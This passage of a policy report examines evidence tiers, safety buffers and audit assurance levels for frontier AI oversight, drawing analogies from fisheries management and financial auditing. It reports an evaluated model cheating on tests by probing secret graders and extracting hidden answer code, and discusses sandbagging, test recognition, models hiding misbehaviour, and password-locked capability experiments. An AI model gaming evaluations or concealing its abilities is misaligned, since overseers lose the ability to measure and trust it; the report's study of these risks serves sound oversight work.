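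OpenAI's recent practice comes closer to a graded system. It has three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring in the research stage, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The model gets more access as evidence of good behaviour accumulates, though OpenAI has no published scale for how much evidence each step requires.

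### Judgement or a formula

Developers have good reasons to rely on judgement. A formula needs an estimate of how wrong the tests tend to be, and nobody has one. Ralston and colleagues could calculate sigma because scientists had assessed the same fish stocks repeatedly over many years. AI models change within months, and so do the tests. If OpenAI had tied its rating of Astra to a score on ExploitBench, the result would have depended on a benchmark that the model may have seen in training. The experts who watched Astra break into a browser had better evidence, which no formula written in advance would have included.

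Judgement also lets developers act early. Anthropic argues that applying ASL-3 protections before it was sure they were needed gave it time to develop and refine them. It considers the question of which protections to apply "far from solved". Excessive caution also does harm, because filters that stop attackers can hinder people fixing security flaws.

These arguments are stronger against a precise formula than against using numbers at all. The EU's assessment factors for chemicals are rough, but a company can see which test would reduce the safety margin applied to its chemical. An AI developer that pays for a better trial or an outside evaluation has no assurance that doing so will reduce the extra caution required of it.

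Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores give some idea of how much developers leave to judgement. They ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The last column of the table below shows what a developer would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12.

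| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Developers could learn least from one another about analysis and evaluation, the area that includes setting thresholds, because their best practices scored lowest there. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A developer that hasn't decided how much risk it accepts can't calculate a buffer, however good its evidence is.

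Most of the policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Some measured risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they have written down. The scoring involved subjective judgement, and the criteria came from a framework that one of the researchers had helped propose. The results also predate Anthropic's version 3 and the changes OpenAI began making to its framework in August 2026.

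Vague wording matters more as laws begin to refer to these policies. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. A developer risks a fine if it commits to a fixed margin and falls short, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had promised only to consider pausing.

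## Audit levels that state how far a conclusion can be trusted

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but someone has to check whether it has. Outside auditors could do this, though a report based on three weeks of testing a model supports weaker conclusions than one based on a year inside the company. Financial auditors have a convention for telling readers how far they can trust a report's conclusions.

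In a limited-assurance review, accountants mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit, then report that they found no reason to think the accounts are materially wrong. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, they also gather their own evidence, for instance by confirming balances with a bank, and give an opinion that the accounts are fair. That opinion is not a guarantee, but it is a stronger statement than a report that they found nothing wrong, and readers who know the convention can tell how much to rely on each.

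*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of AI developers. Each level states how far an auditor's conclusion can be trusted, not how safe the company is. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### The four levels

Level 1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one AI system that takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors use several versions of the model through the company's API and can switch off the filters that block some requests and answers. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, attack the system to a limited extent, read the documents the company provides and interview key staff. They can find dangers that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They could miss an ability that appears only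 with sophisticated elicitation. They could also miss a system the company hasn't mentioned, because they take most of the company's statements at face value.

At level 2 (moderate assurance), auditors spend months at the company and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of computing use, past incidents and decisions. They repeat some of the company's evaluations, look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. These checks should catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results. Auditors still assume the samples they examined are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them.

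A level 3 (high assurance) audit lasts years. Auditors have full access to every model and its training data, can examine any system or decision, and monitor the company continuously. They should detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. They have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

Level 4 (very high assurance) is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings without warning, check logs that reveal tampering, and take apart samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and think it might one day help verify an AI agreement between the US and China. Someone could still evade these checks with an entirely new method.

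The higher levels also cover more of the company, because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the whole. A company may control its public model well but have few safeguards on a more dangerous internal one, or secure its public service but leave its model weights poorly protected. The company may also combine components that are safe separately but not together, or loosen a filter the week after the audit.

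### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop users from getting help with biological weapons. The wording in this table is invented, but it follows the pattern of Brundage and colleagues' example conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor could write | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In three weeks of testing through the API, we found no reliable way past this model's filters." | Whether more skilled attackers would get through, and whether the company described its safeguards accurately |
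| 2 | "We repeated a sample of the company's filter tests with the same results, and confirmed that the public product uses these filters." | Whether the tests and systems outside the sample are as good, and whether the company is hiding anything |
| 3 | "We monitored every major deployment this year, and the filters ran on all of them." | Whether anyone has compromised the monitoring |
| 4 | "Logs and hardware checks confirm that nobody ran the model without its filters, even allowing for attempts to hide it." | Whether someone used a method of evasion unknown to the designers of the checks |

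Moving up the levels mostly reduces how much the auditor has to trust the company, and does less to show that the filters work. At level 4, an auditor could be almost certain that the filters were always on, but an attacker might still get past them the next day.

Deeper access helps with some of the assumptions behind the tests. For example, auditors who can see a model's inner workings are more likely to notice if it is deliberately underperforming. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even a level 3 audit may miss weaknesses common to the whole industry. If nobody can reliably tell when a model recognises a test, an honest company with a high assurance level can still be wrong about how its model will behave.

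### Why the proposal starts low

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that in the past year released or built a system within three months of the best at the time.

Cost is one reason not to ask for more, but a weak one for large developers. Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Several US state laws begin to treat a developer as large at $500 million in annual revenue, and $5 million a year would be 1% of that.

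Feasibility is a better reason. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They also warned that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners.

The drawback of starting low is that auditors at levels 1 and 2 assume the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues say higher levels may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and developers racing to release the best model plausibly do.

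### What should follow from a weak audit

An assurance level shows how far a conclusion can be trusted. A fisheries tier also determines what happens when the evidence is weak. When west coast scientists place a stock in category 3, its catch limit drops by at least 22% under the current defaults. A level 1 label on an audit report doesn't by itself restrict the developer, which could release its model on the same terms as a competitor with a level 3 audit.

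The proposal does attach some consequences to missing evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Governments could refuse to buy AI for health or defence unless it has passed an audit at a specified level, and could demand higher levels from developers that cross higher thresholds. But the proposal has no equivalent of the wider safety margin that EU chemical rules apply when there is little test data.

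Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a general rule that could connect the two:

take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here D is a decision, such as releasing a model, and Conf(D | E) is how much confidence, from 0 to 1, the available evidence E justifies in the claim that D is the right decision. The threshold τ(D) is higher when a mistake would be worse, and somebody must set it in advance. If confidence is below the threshold, the decision maker can wait, gather more evidence or add controls to compensate.

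Suppose a regulator requires a confidence of 0.80 for offering a model through a monitored service and 0.95 for publishing its weights, which nobody can take back. If the evidence supports a confidence of 0.85 in each decision, the developer may offer the service but not publish the weights.

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the rule with two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised trial and records each time a doctor overrules it. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can justify relying on the system, even though the system performs equally well in both. The larger cuts for data-poor fish stocks follow the same logic.

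The threshold keeps the choice about risk separate from the quality of the evidence, much as P* does. But Srivastava and Sah treat the confidence score as a concept and leave whoever applies the rule to decide how to measure it. An assurance level could be a rough substitute for that score. A regulator would specify the level each decision requires and the restrictions on a developer whose audit falls below it. These restrictions would serve as a buffer.

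Deciding how strict oversight should be at each audit level would be harder without a record of how often conclusions at that level turn out to be wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as a check on auditors, that an oversight body have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. Those comparisons could begin such a record. Ralston and colleagues obtained the west coast's first sigma from repeated stock assessments in much the same way. As with the stock assessments, the comparison would miss errors caused by a wrong assumption that both teams shared, because their conclusions would agree.

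### Audit laws and pledges

Illinois was the first US state to make outside audits compulsory for frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that doesn't get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

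The law doesn't specify an assurance level. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, though the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict their notes. They must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", what methods they used and what kind of information they reviewed. A careful reader might infer the approximate assurance level from the report, if the developer hasn't redacted too much.

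The Illinois audit also concerns compliance with the law, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with strict commitments.

California regulates the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register from 2029. SB 813 adds a voluntary government credential. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, although an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. An executive order on 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

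California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for credentialed auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has yet to write many of the details, so those standards could still include assurance levels. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the one-page document sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test and names no auditors.

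Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised that month to host external evaluators inside their companies. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts, according to a CNBC report that also appears as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and who they would report to.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators in frontier companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). But Tam reports in *United States* that the federal proposals for compulsory audits had not become law by late November. Earlier that month, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) urged California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, because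 the state's main AI safety law relies on government to check what companies disclose.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Illinois law requires an auditor who finds a serious problem to describe it and allows the auditor to recommend improvements, but the audit clause doesn't require the developer to withdraw the model.

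### Independence, capacity and false comfort

The company under audit usually pays the auditor. Illinois bars payments that depend on the result, and bars each side from holding a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues think banning result-dependent payments is not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They want progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the developer. However, their scheme allows the developer to pay the auditor below level 3, so the conflict of interest remains at the levels that are feasible now.

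They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, one client can often provide no more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If every client paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a looser limit because there are so few frontier developers. Several contributors have a potential conflict of interest because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from the proposal.

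Independence also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. At level 2, staff interviews are one of the main ways to find out whether a company follows its policies, so fear of speaking would weaken the audit even if the auditor had every document.

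Capacity is also a problem, because the evaluators that developers are turning to are mostly small non-profits. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (fathomai), practitioners say that expertise is split between people who understand auditing and people who understand how AI fails, and that clients can't tell which firms are competent. California's register may help clients find auditors, but auditors register mainly by disclosing their qualifications and procedures, which doesn't prove that they are competent.

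Brundage and colleagues would expand the supply of auditors with accreditation, training for academic researchers, and teams that combine large accounting firms with AI specialists. They would also give careful auditors some legal protection, since one lawsuit from a developer could ruin a small firm. These steps are sensible but take time, and Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

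There is little evidence so far on how well outside assurance works. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried an assurance process on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. The process identified problems specific to each system, and six experts gave their views on the process. Neither system resembles a frontier model whose developer might have reasons to hide something.

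A weak audit could do harm if it leads people to trust a model more. Brundage and colleagues respond that reports should state their level, scope and assumptions, and that an oversight body should be able to strip bad auditors of their credentials. Stating the level would help only readers who know what it means. Brundage and colleagues concede that a level 1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. In Illinois, two developers could both publish reports that they had "substantially complied", one based on three weeks of work and the other on six months.

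Assurance levels matter more when audits bring legal benefits. If any audit reduces a developer's liability, the developer has a reason to buy the cheapest one that qualifies. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. California could avoid this by making the legal benefit depend on the assurance level.

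## Applying evidence tiers to AI evaluations: a worked example

A fisheries-style scheme would add a buffer when the evidence is weak, which assurance levels don't do. The scheme below is an illustration that no regulator uses, and its minimum sigmas are invented.

In fisheries, the buffer lowers the permitted catch, because the dangerous mistake is to overestimate how much fishing a stock can stand. With AI, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the model, so the buffer has to raise the estimate:

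capability to assume = estimated capability × exp(z × sigma)

P* is now the probability the regulator will tolerate of the model being more capable than the assumed figure. Because the risk is that the model's true capability is above the estimate, z is positive: 0.253 for a P* of 40% and 1.645 for 5%. If the assumed figure reaches the capability threshold, the developer has to apply the stronger safeguards.

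### Four tiers

| Tier | What the evidence can estimate | Example | Minimum sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A measured effect on a real harm | A trial of how much more often people succeed at a dangerous task with the model | 0.25 |
| 2 | A measured score on a proxy | The length of software task a model can complete | 0.50 |
| 3 | A bounded expert judgement | A range that experts give after examining a company's records | 1.00 |
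| 4 | Nothing usable | A few quick tests that the model failed | None: the model counts as over the threshold |

Assessors take sigma from the evidence's margin of error, or use the tier's minimum if that is larger. The minimums double from one tier to the next, as they do on the west coast, but even less evidence supports them.

The same type of test can produce evidence in different tiers. Expert red-teamers might report a success rate against realistic targets, which is a proxy score, or only an opinion about what attackers could do. A developer that adds 1,000 questions to a written biology exam still has a proxy score.

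The 2025 laboratory trial with novices comes closest to tier 1, although its tasks only modelled the real harm. AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 sigmas wide, so sigma is about 0.32. A regulator that accepted a 40% chance of underestimating the effect would assume a factor of 1.5, and one that accepted 5% would assume 2.4. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were a doubling, only the second regulator would require them.

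METR's recent study of Anthropic is an example of tier 3. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public version.

If that range is a 95% interval, sigma is only 0.21, so a judgement that outsiders can't check looks more precise than the laboratory trial. The minimum sigma stops confident experts from getting a small buffer, and here it would change the outcome. Anthropic's own threshold is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone accounts for a pace of roughly 1.8. With a P* of 40%, a sigma of 0.21 raises that to 1.9, just under the threshold, while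 the tier's minimum of 1.00 raises it to 2.3. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

### Three readings of one model

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a tier 2 measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up.

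METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to get information about the secret tests used to grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon once with those runs excluded and once with them counted as successes. The last three columns of the table were calculated for this report.

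| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Sigma | Assumed horizon at P* 40% | Assumed horizon at P* 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 0.53 | 12.9 hours | 27 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 1.73 | 110 hours | About 1,200 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | – | – | – |

Suppose regulators required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 16 hours. On METR's standard scoring and these assumptions, there is about a 26% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon is longer than that. A regulator with a P* of 40% would therefore treat the model as safely below the threshold, while one with a P* of 5% would treat it as well above, even if they agreed completely about the evidence.

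But the choice of scoring matters far more than P*. Lowering P* from 40% to 5% roughly doubles the assumed horizon. Leaving out the runs with cheating multiplies the estimate by more than six before anyone applies a buffer, and counting them as successes multiplies it by at least 24. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the 5% buffer equals about five months of progress, and the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half.

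The calculation also approximates METR's interval as the middle 95% of a lognormal distribution centred on the estimate. But the estimate of 11.3 hours is nearer to the lower bound of 5 than to the upper bound of 40, even on a logarithmic scale. Using only the upper half of the interval gives a sigma of 0.64, which raises the 5% figure from 27 hours to about 33. The approximation is much worse for the 71-hour reading, whose interval is extremely lopsided.

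METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Its suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and since May its *Task-Completion Time Horizons* page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 27-hour figure is therefore a cautious assumption rather than a finding that the model can do tasks that long.

### Which scoring is right?

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may have been able to but found the shortcut first. Counting cheating as success assumes that the shortcut shows the same ability as the real solution. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids both assumptions, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable.

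How much credit GPT-5.6 Sol should get for stealing an answer may depend on the threat. An evaluator who wants to know whether it could carry out long research projects should give it little credit, but one worried about hacking should perhaps give it a lot, because finding a way into hidden source code is close to the ability they are worried about.

When METR's standard scoring feeds into a threshold, the more a model cheats, the lower its measured capability and the lighter its safeguards. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, a developer could lower a model's score by rewording them, without making the model less capable.

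A regulator could combine the readings by weighting each scoring assumption by how likely it seems. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10% on the first, second and third assumptions, the chance that the true horizon is over 16 hours would be about 50%, and with a P* of 40% the model would need the stronger safeguards. With weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the chance would be about 38% and the model wouldn't need them. Weighting the readings is more honest than picking one, but the weights are guesses, and a small change in them can reverse the decision.

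METR in effect moved down a tier. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and couldn't fully automate AI research. This is an expert judgement, but it lacks the numerical range that tier 3 requires. METR also notes that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, but says their review didn't change its conclusions.

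### Errors outside the interval

The buffer responds sensibly in one respect, because sigma tends to grow when a test runs short of hard enough tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, which gives a sigma of 0.39. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model much closer to the limits of the suite, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That gives a sigma of 0.66. An out-of-date test would therefore bring a bigger buffer without a change to the rule.

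But the interval comes from resampling METR's tasks and the model's attempts at them, so it doesn't include uncertainty about the rest of the method. METR found that several other reasonable choices of method would have changed the result for Opus 4.6. Five of the longer public tasks, all on AI research, made a large difference. Without the public tasks, the horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

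Another of METR's checks found that Opus 4.6's horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12 if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the curve shallower and moved the crossing point towards longer tasks. Better performance would therefore have lowered the estimate, which is undesirable in a measure that triggers safeguards.

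Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people adds further error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post whose code was mostly written by AI, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the intervals widen by 14% once they include this uncertainty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would raise the 5% figure from 27 hours to just over 30. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which alone would use up almost the entire 5% buffer.

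Even the direction of this error is uncertain. METR expects it to inflate the horizons of the best models, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a threshold defined as "six months ahead of the models we understand" might be easier to apply than one defined in hours.

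The largest gap is between the proxy and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents complete research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded less than 50% of the time on tasks much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest reading in June. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming.

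In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the task lengths at which OpenAI's and Google's agents succeed 80% of the time with the lengths predicted from benchmarks. The two differ by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These figures are rough because he derived the predicted lengths from a general index of AI ability and adjusted OpenAI's data for faulty or ambiguous tasks. Part of the gap may also arise because METR times people who are new to a project.

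Still, a factor anywhere near 33 is much larger than any buffer in the table. It also works in the opposite direction, since it suggests that the proxy makes models look more capable than they are. This does not justify dropping the buffer, because the benchmark may be a poor guide to research but a fairly good one to hacking. Research is messy and success is hard to define, whereas a hacker who breaks into a system usually knows at once that the attempt worked.

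Longer and messier tasks would help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. That result would be hard to put on the same scale as one from a 12-hour programming task.

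### Putting different evaluations on one scale

Fisheries tiers work partly because they produce the same kind of number for every stock, a catch in tonnes. AI evaluations produce hours, success rates, multiples and opinions, so a minimum sigma that is sensible for one quantity can be absurd for another. In tier 3, a P* of 5% multiplies any estimate by about five. For a time horizon, an increase of that size is less than a year of progress at the recent rate. For the pace of research at Anthropic, it would raise METR's estimate from 2 to more than 10, over three times the top of METR's own range.

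One response is for the regulator to list the assumptions behind each conclusion and set the tier by the least certain one. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading would drop to tier 3 or 4 because of the cheating, however many tasks METR added. Developers would then have a reason to fix the worst problem first instead of collecting more of whatever evidence is easiest to produce.

Applied strictly, though, this would put almost every evaluation in the bottom tier, because nobody can yet show reliably that a model didn't recognise a test, however good the rest of the evidence is. A milder version would count only the assumptions that could change the decision. How METR scored the cheating would matter a great deal if the threshold were 16 hours, but not if it were 4 hours, because even the lower ends of the two intervals are 5 and 13 hours.

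Another option is to **set up separate tiers for each threat**. Assessors of hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research would each have their own thresholds and minimum sigmas, and could treat the same evidence differently. For example, the hacking assessors might count GPT-5.6 Sol's stolen answers as successes while the research assessors counted them as failures. The regulator could aim for equal risk among models within each threat, but could not tell whether a model in tier 2 for hacking was as safe as one in tier 2 for biology.

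A regulator could also drop the common scale and require a written argument for each model, as in the Validity Case proposal. This approach suits unusual evidence best, but it loses the main benefit of tiers, that developers can see in advance how better evidence would change their oversight.

The most workable combination seems to be separate tiers for each threat, graded by the weakest assumption that could change the decision. This would keep the numbers meaningful and still reward developers for better evidence, but regulators would have to do much more work, since they would need experts on every threat.

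Any of these schemes can miss a risk that nobody tests for. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that evaluators who organise their work by method, such as automated tests or expert red-teaming, can complete every test and still overlook whole groups of users. They focus on age, describing cases such as a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and blame developers for testing against an imagined typical adult.

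They propose a matrix of six life stages and five traits that affect how a system can hurt someone, such as the ability to understand what the system is or to stop using it. Coverage would be the share of cells that have an assigned test, a baseline for comparison, and a level at which somebody must act. If nine of the 30 cells had all three, coverage would be 30%. They still group their evaluations into three tiers by method, but tie each evaluation to particular cells.

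Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the five traits are hypotheses that nobody has fully validated, and their harms are mostly different from the ones that capability thresholds address. But the idea of measuring coverage would carry over. A regulator could make a table with threats as rows and routes to harm as columns, then assign an evidence tier to each cell. An empty cell would be tier 4, so a developer couldn't earn a smaller buffer for hacking by running more tests on biology. Coverage alone wouldn't be enough, because a cell counts as covered whether its test is good or bad.

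### Testing the tiers on models with known abilities

Researchers can't simulate a frontier model the way fisheries scientists simulate a fish stock, but they could partly make up for this by planting abilities in real models and checking whether testers find them.

Researchers might start with a model that openly completes ten-hour tasks. They would train many copies to fail tasks above a certain length unless the prompt contains a password, with a different length for each copy. Test teams without the password would then evaluate the copies. Some teams would have only a short exam, some would have long tasks and several harnesses, and others would have permission to train the copies further. The researchers would place each result in a tier, add the buffer, and then use the password to measure the copy's true ability. If the regulator had chosen a P* of 5% and true ability exceeded assumed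 ability in 20 out of 100 copies, the buffer would be too small.

Running every copy under every tier would show whether the tiers carried equal risk, much as Dichmont and colleagues ran each species under each tier's rules. It would also provide evidence for setting the minimum sigmas. If teams with short exams made errors four times as large as those of teams with long tasks, the regulator could set larger buffers for short exams.

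The comparison would need many copies. With 20 copies and a buffer that worked exactly as intended, there would be a 36% chance of no failures, so seeing none would prove little.

The "true" ability would also not be fully known, because the researchers would have measured the original model with the same kind of tests, which give only a lower bound. An ability locked behind a password may be easier or harder to uncover than one that a model hides for reasons of its own. Researchers can only lock abilities that a model already has or can be taught, which leaves out the most worrying ones.

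A tier system could also favor a model that has learned to hide its misbehavior. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. But that model would have fewer disputed runs and a narrower spread of readings, so its evidence would look better.

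The simulations of fishing also include what people do with the results. An equivalent test for AI would have to include developers who train the next model while waiting for results, and attackers who adapt to the safeguards. Tests with planted abilities cover only the first few steps, from evidence to classification.

### Taking sigma from repeated estimates

When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated older models, and so began to produce something like the repeated stock assessments behind the west coast's sigma. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11% (METR, 2026).

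Treating each pair of estimates as two assessments of one stock gives a sigma of about 0.37, almost the same as the west coast's original 0.36. The match is a coincidence, and the figure is unreliable. It rests on four models that METR chose because they explained a change in the trend, so estimates for other models may have changed less. On the other hand, the old and new suites share many tasks, which keeps the estimates closer together than independent ones would be. The changes were also biased by capability, with estimates for older models moving down and those for newer models moving up.

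In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Treated as a difference between two estimates, a 20% drop corresponds to a sigma of only about 0.16. The mistake had shifted the horizons of recent models in the same direction, so averaging over more of them would not have revealed it. Corrections like this show how far a careful group can be wrong about its own method, but they are a weak basis for a buffer because they record only the mistakes that somebody has found. A main contributor to METR's original study had already warned in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

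A better source would be several teams testing the same model with their own tasks and tools. When METR scored one set of runs from GPT-5.6 Sol, it got readings that differed by a factor of 24, and no amount of rerunning the standard analysis would have revealed that spread.

Regulators could also back-test the tiers, as banking supervisors do with risk models. When each AI model was released, they would record the capability they had assumed for it. If anyone later got the model to exceed that level, perhaps with improved tools, that would count as an exception. With a P* of 5%, there should be about one exception for every 20 models.

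The record would build up slowly, because a developer may release only a few major models a year, while a bank has 250 trading days. If the buffers were failing 20% of the time instead of 5%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no more than one exception in ten models. People also stop working on old models when better ones come out, so some underestimates would never be discovered. Regulators could get more data by pooling records across developers and by paying testers to return to older models.

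Learning how a score relates to harm requires a proxy score and a measured effect for the same model. Planted abilities and repeated estimates would not provide this. A team might recover every hidden ability, and five groups might agree on a 12-hour time horizon, without anyone learning whether a model with that horizon can break into a hospital's network. The written biology tests and the 2025 laboratory trial supply one rough pair of score and effect. A few dozen such pairs, covering several threats, would give regulators a first estimate of how wrong they could be when relying on a tier 2 score.

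## Keeping the evidence current and honest

Someone would have to pay for those paired tests, repeat them as models and tools change, and publish the results that make a model look dangerous. Fisheries managers face similar problems with their surveys and have tried some solutions.

### What precision costs

Dichmont and colleagues compared the cost of assessing eight Australian stocks with the precision of the results. Three of the stocks largely determine the relationship they found.

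| Stock | Cost of the assessment | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror dory | About A$70,000 | 1.86 |
| Blue grenadier | Over A$100,000 | 0.16 |
| Orange roughy | Over A$300,000 | 0.11 |

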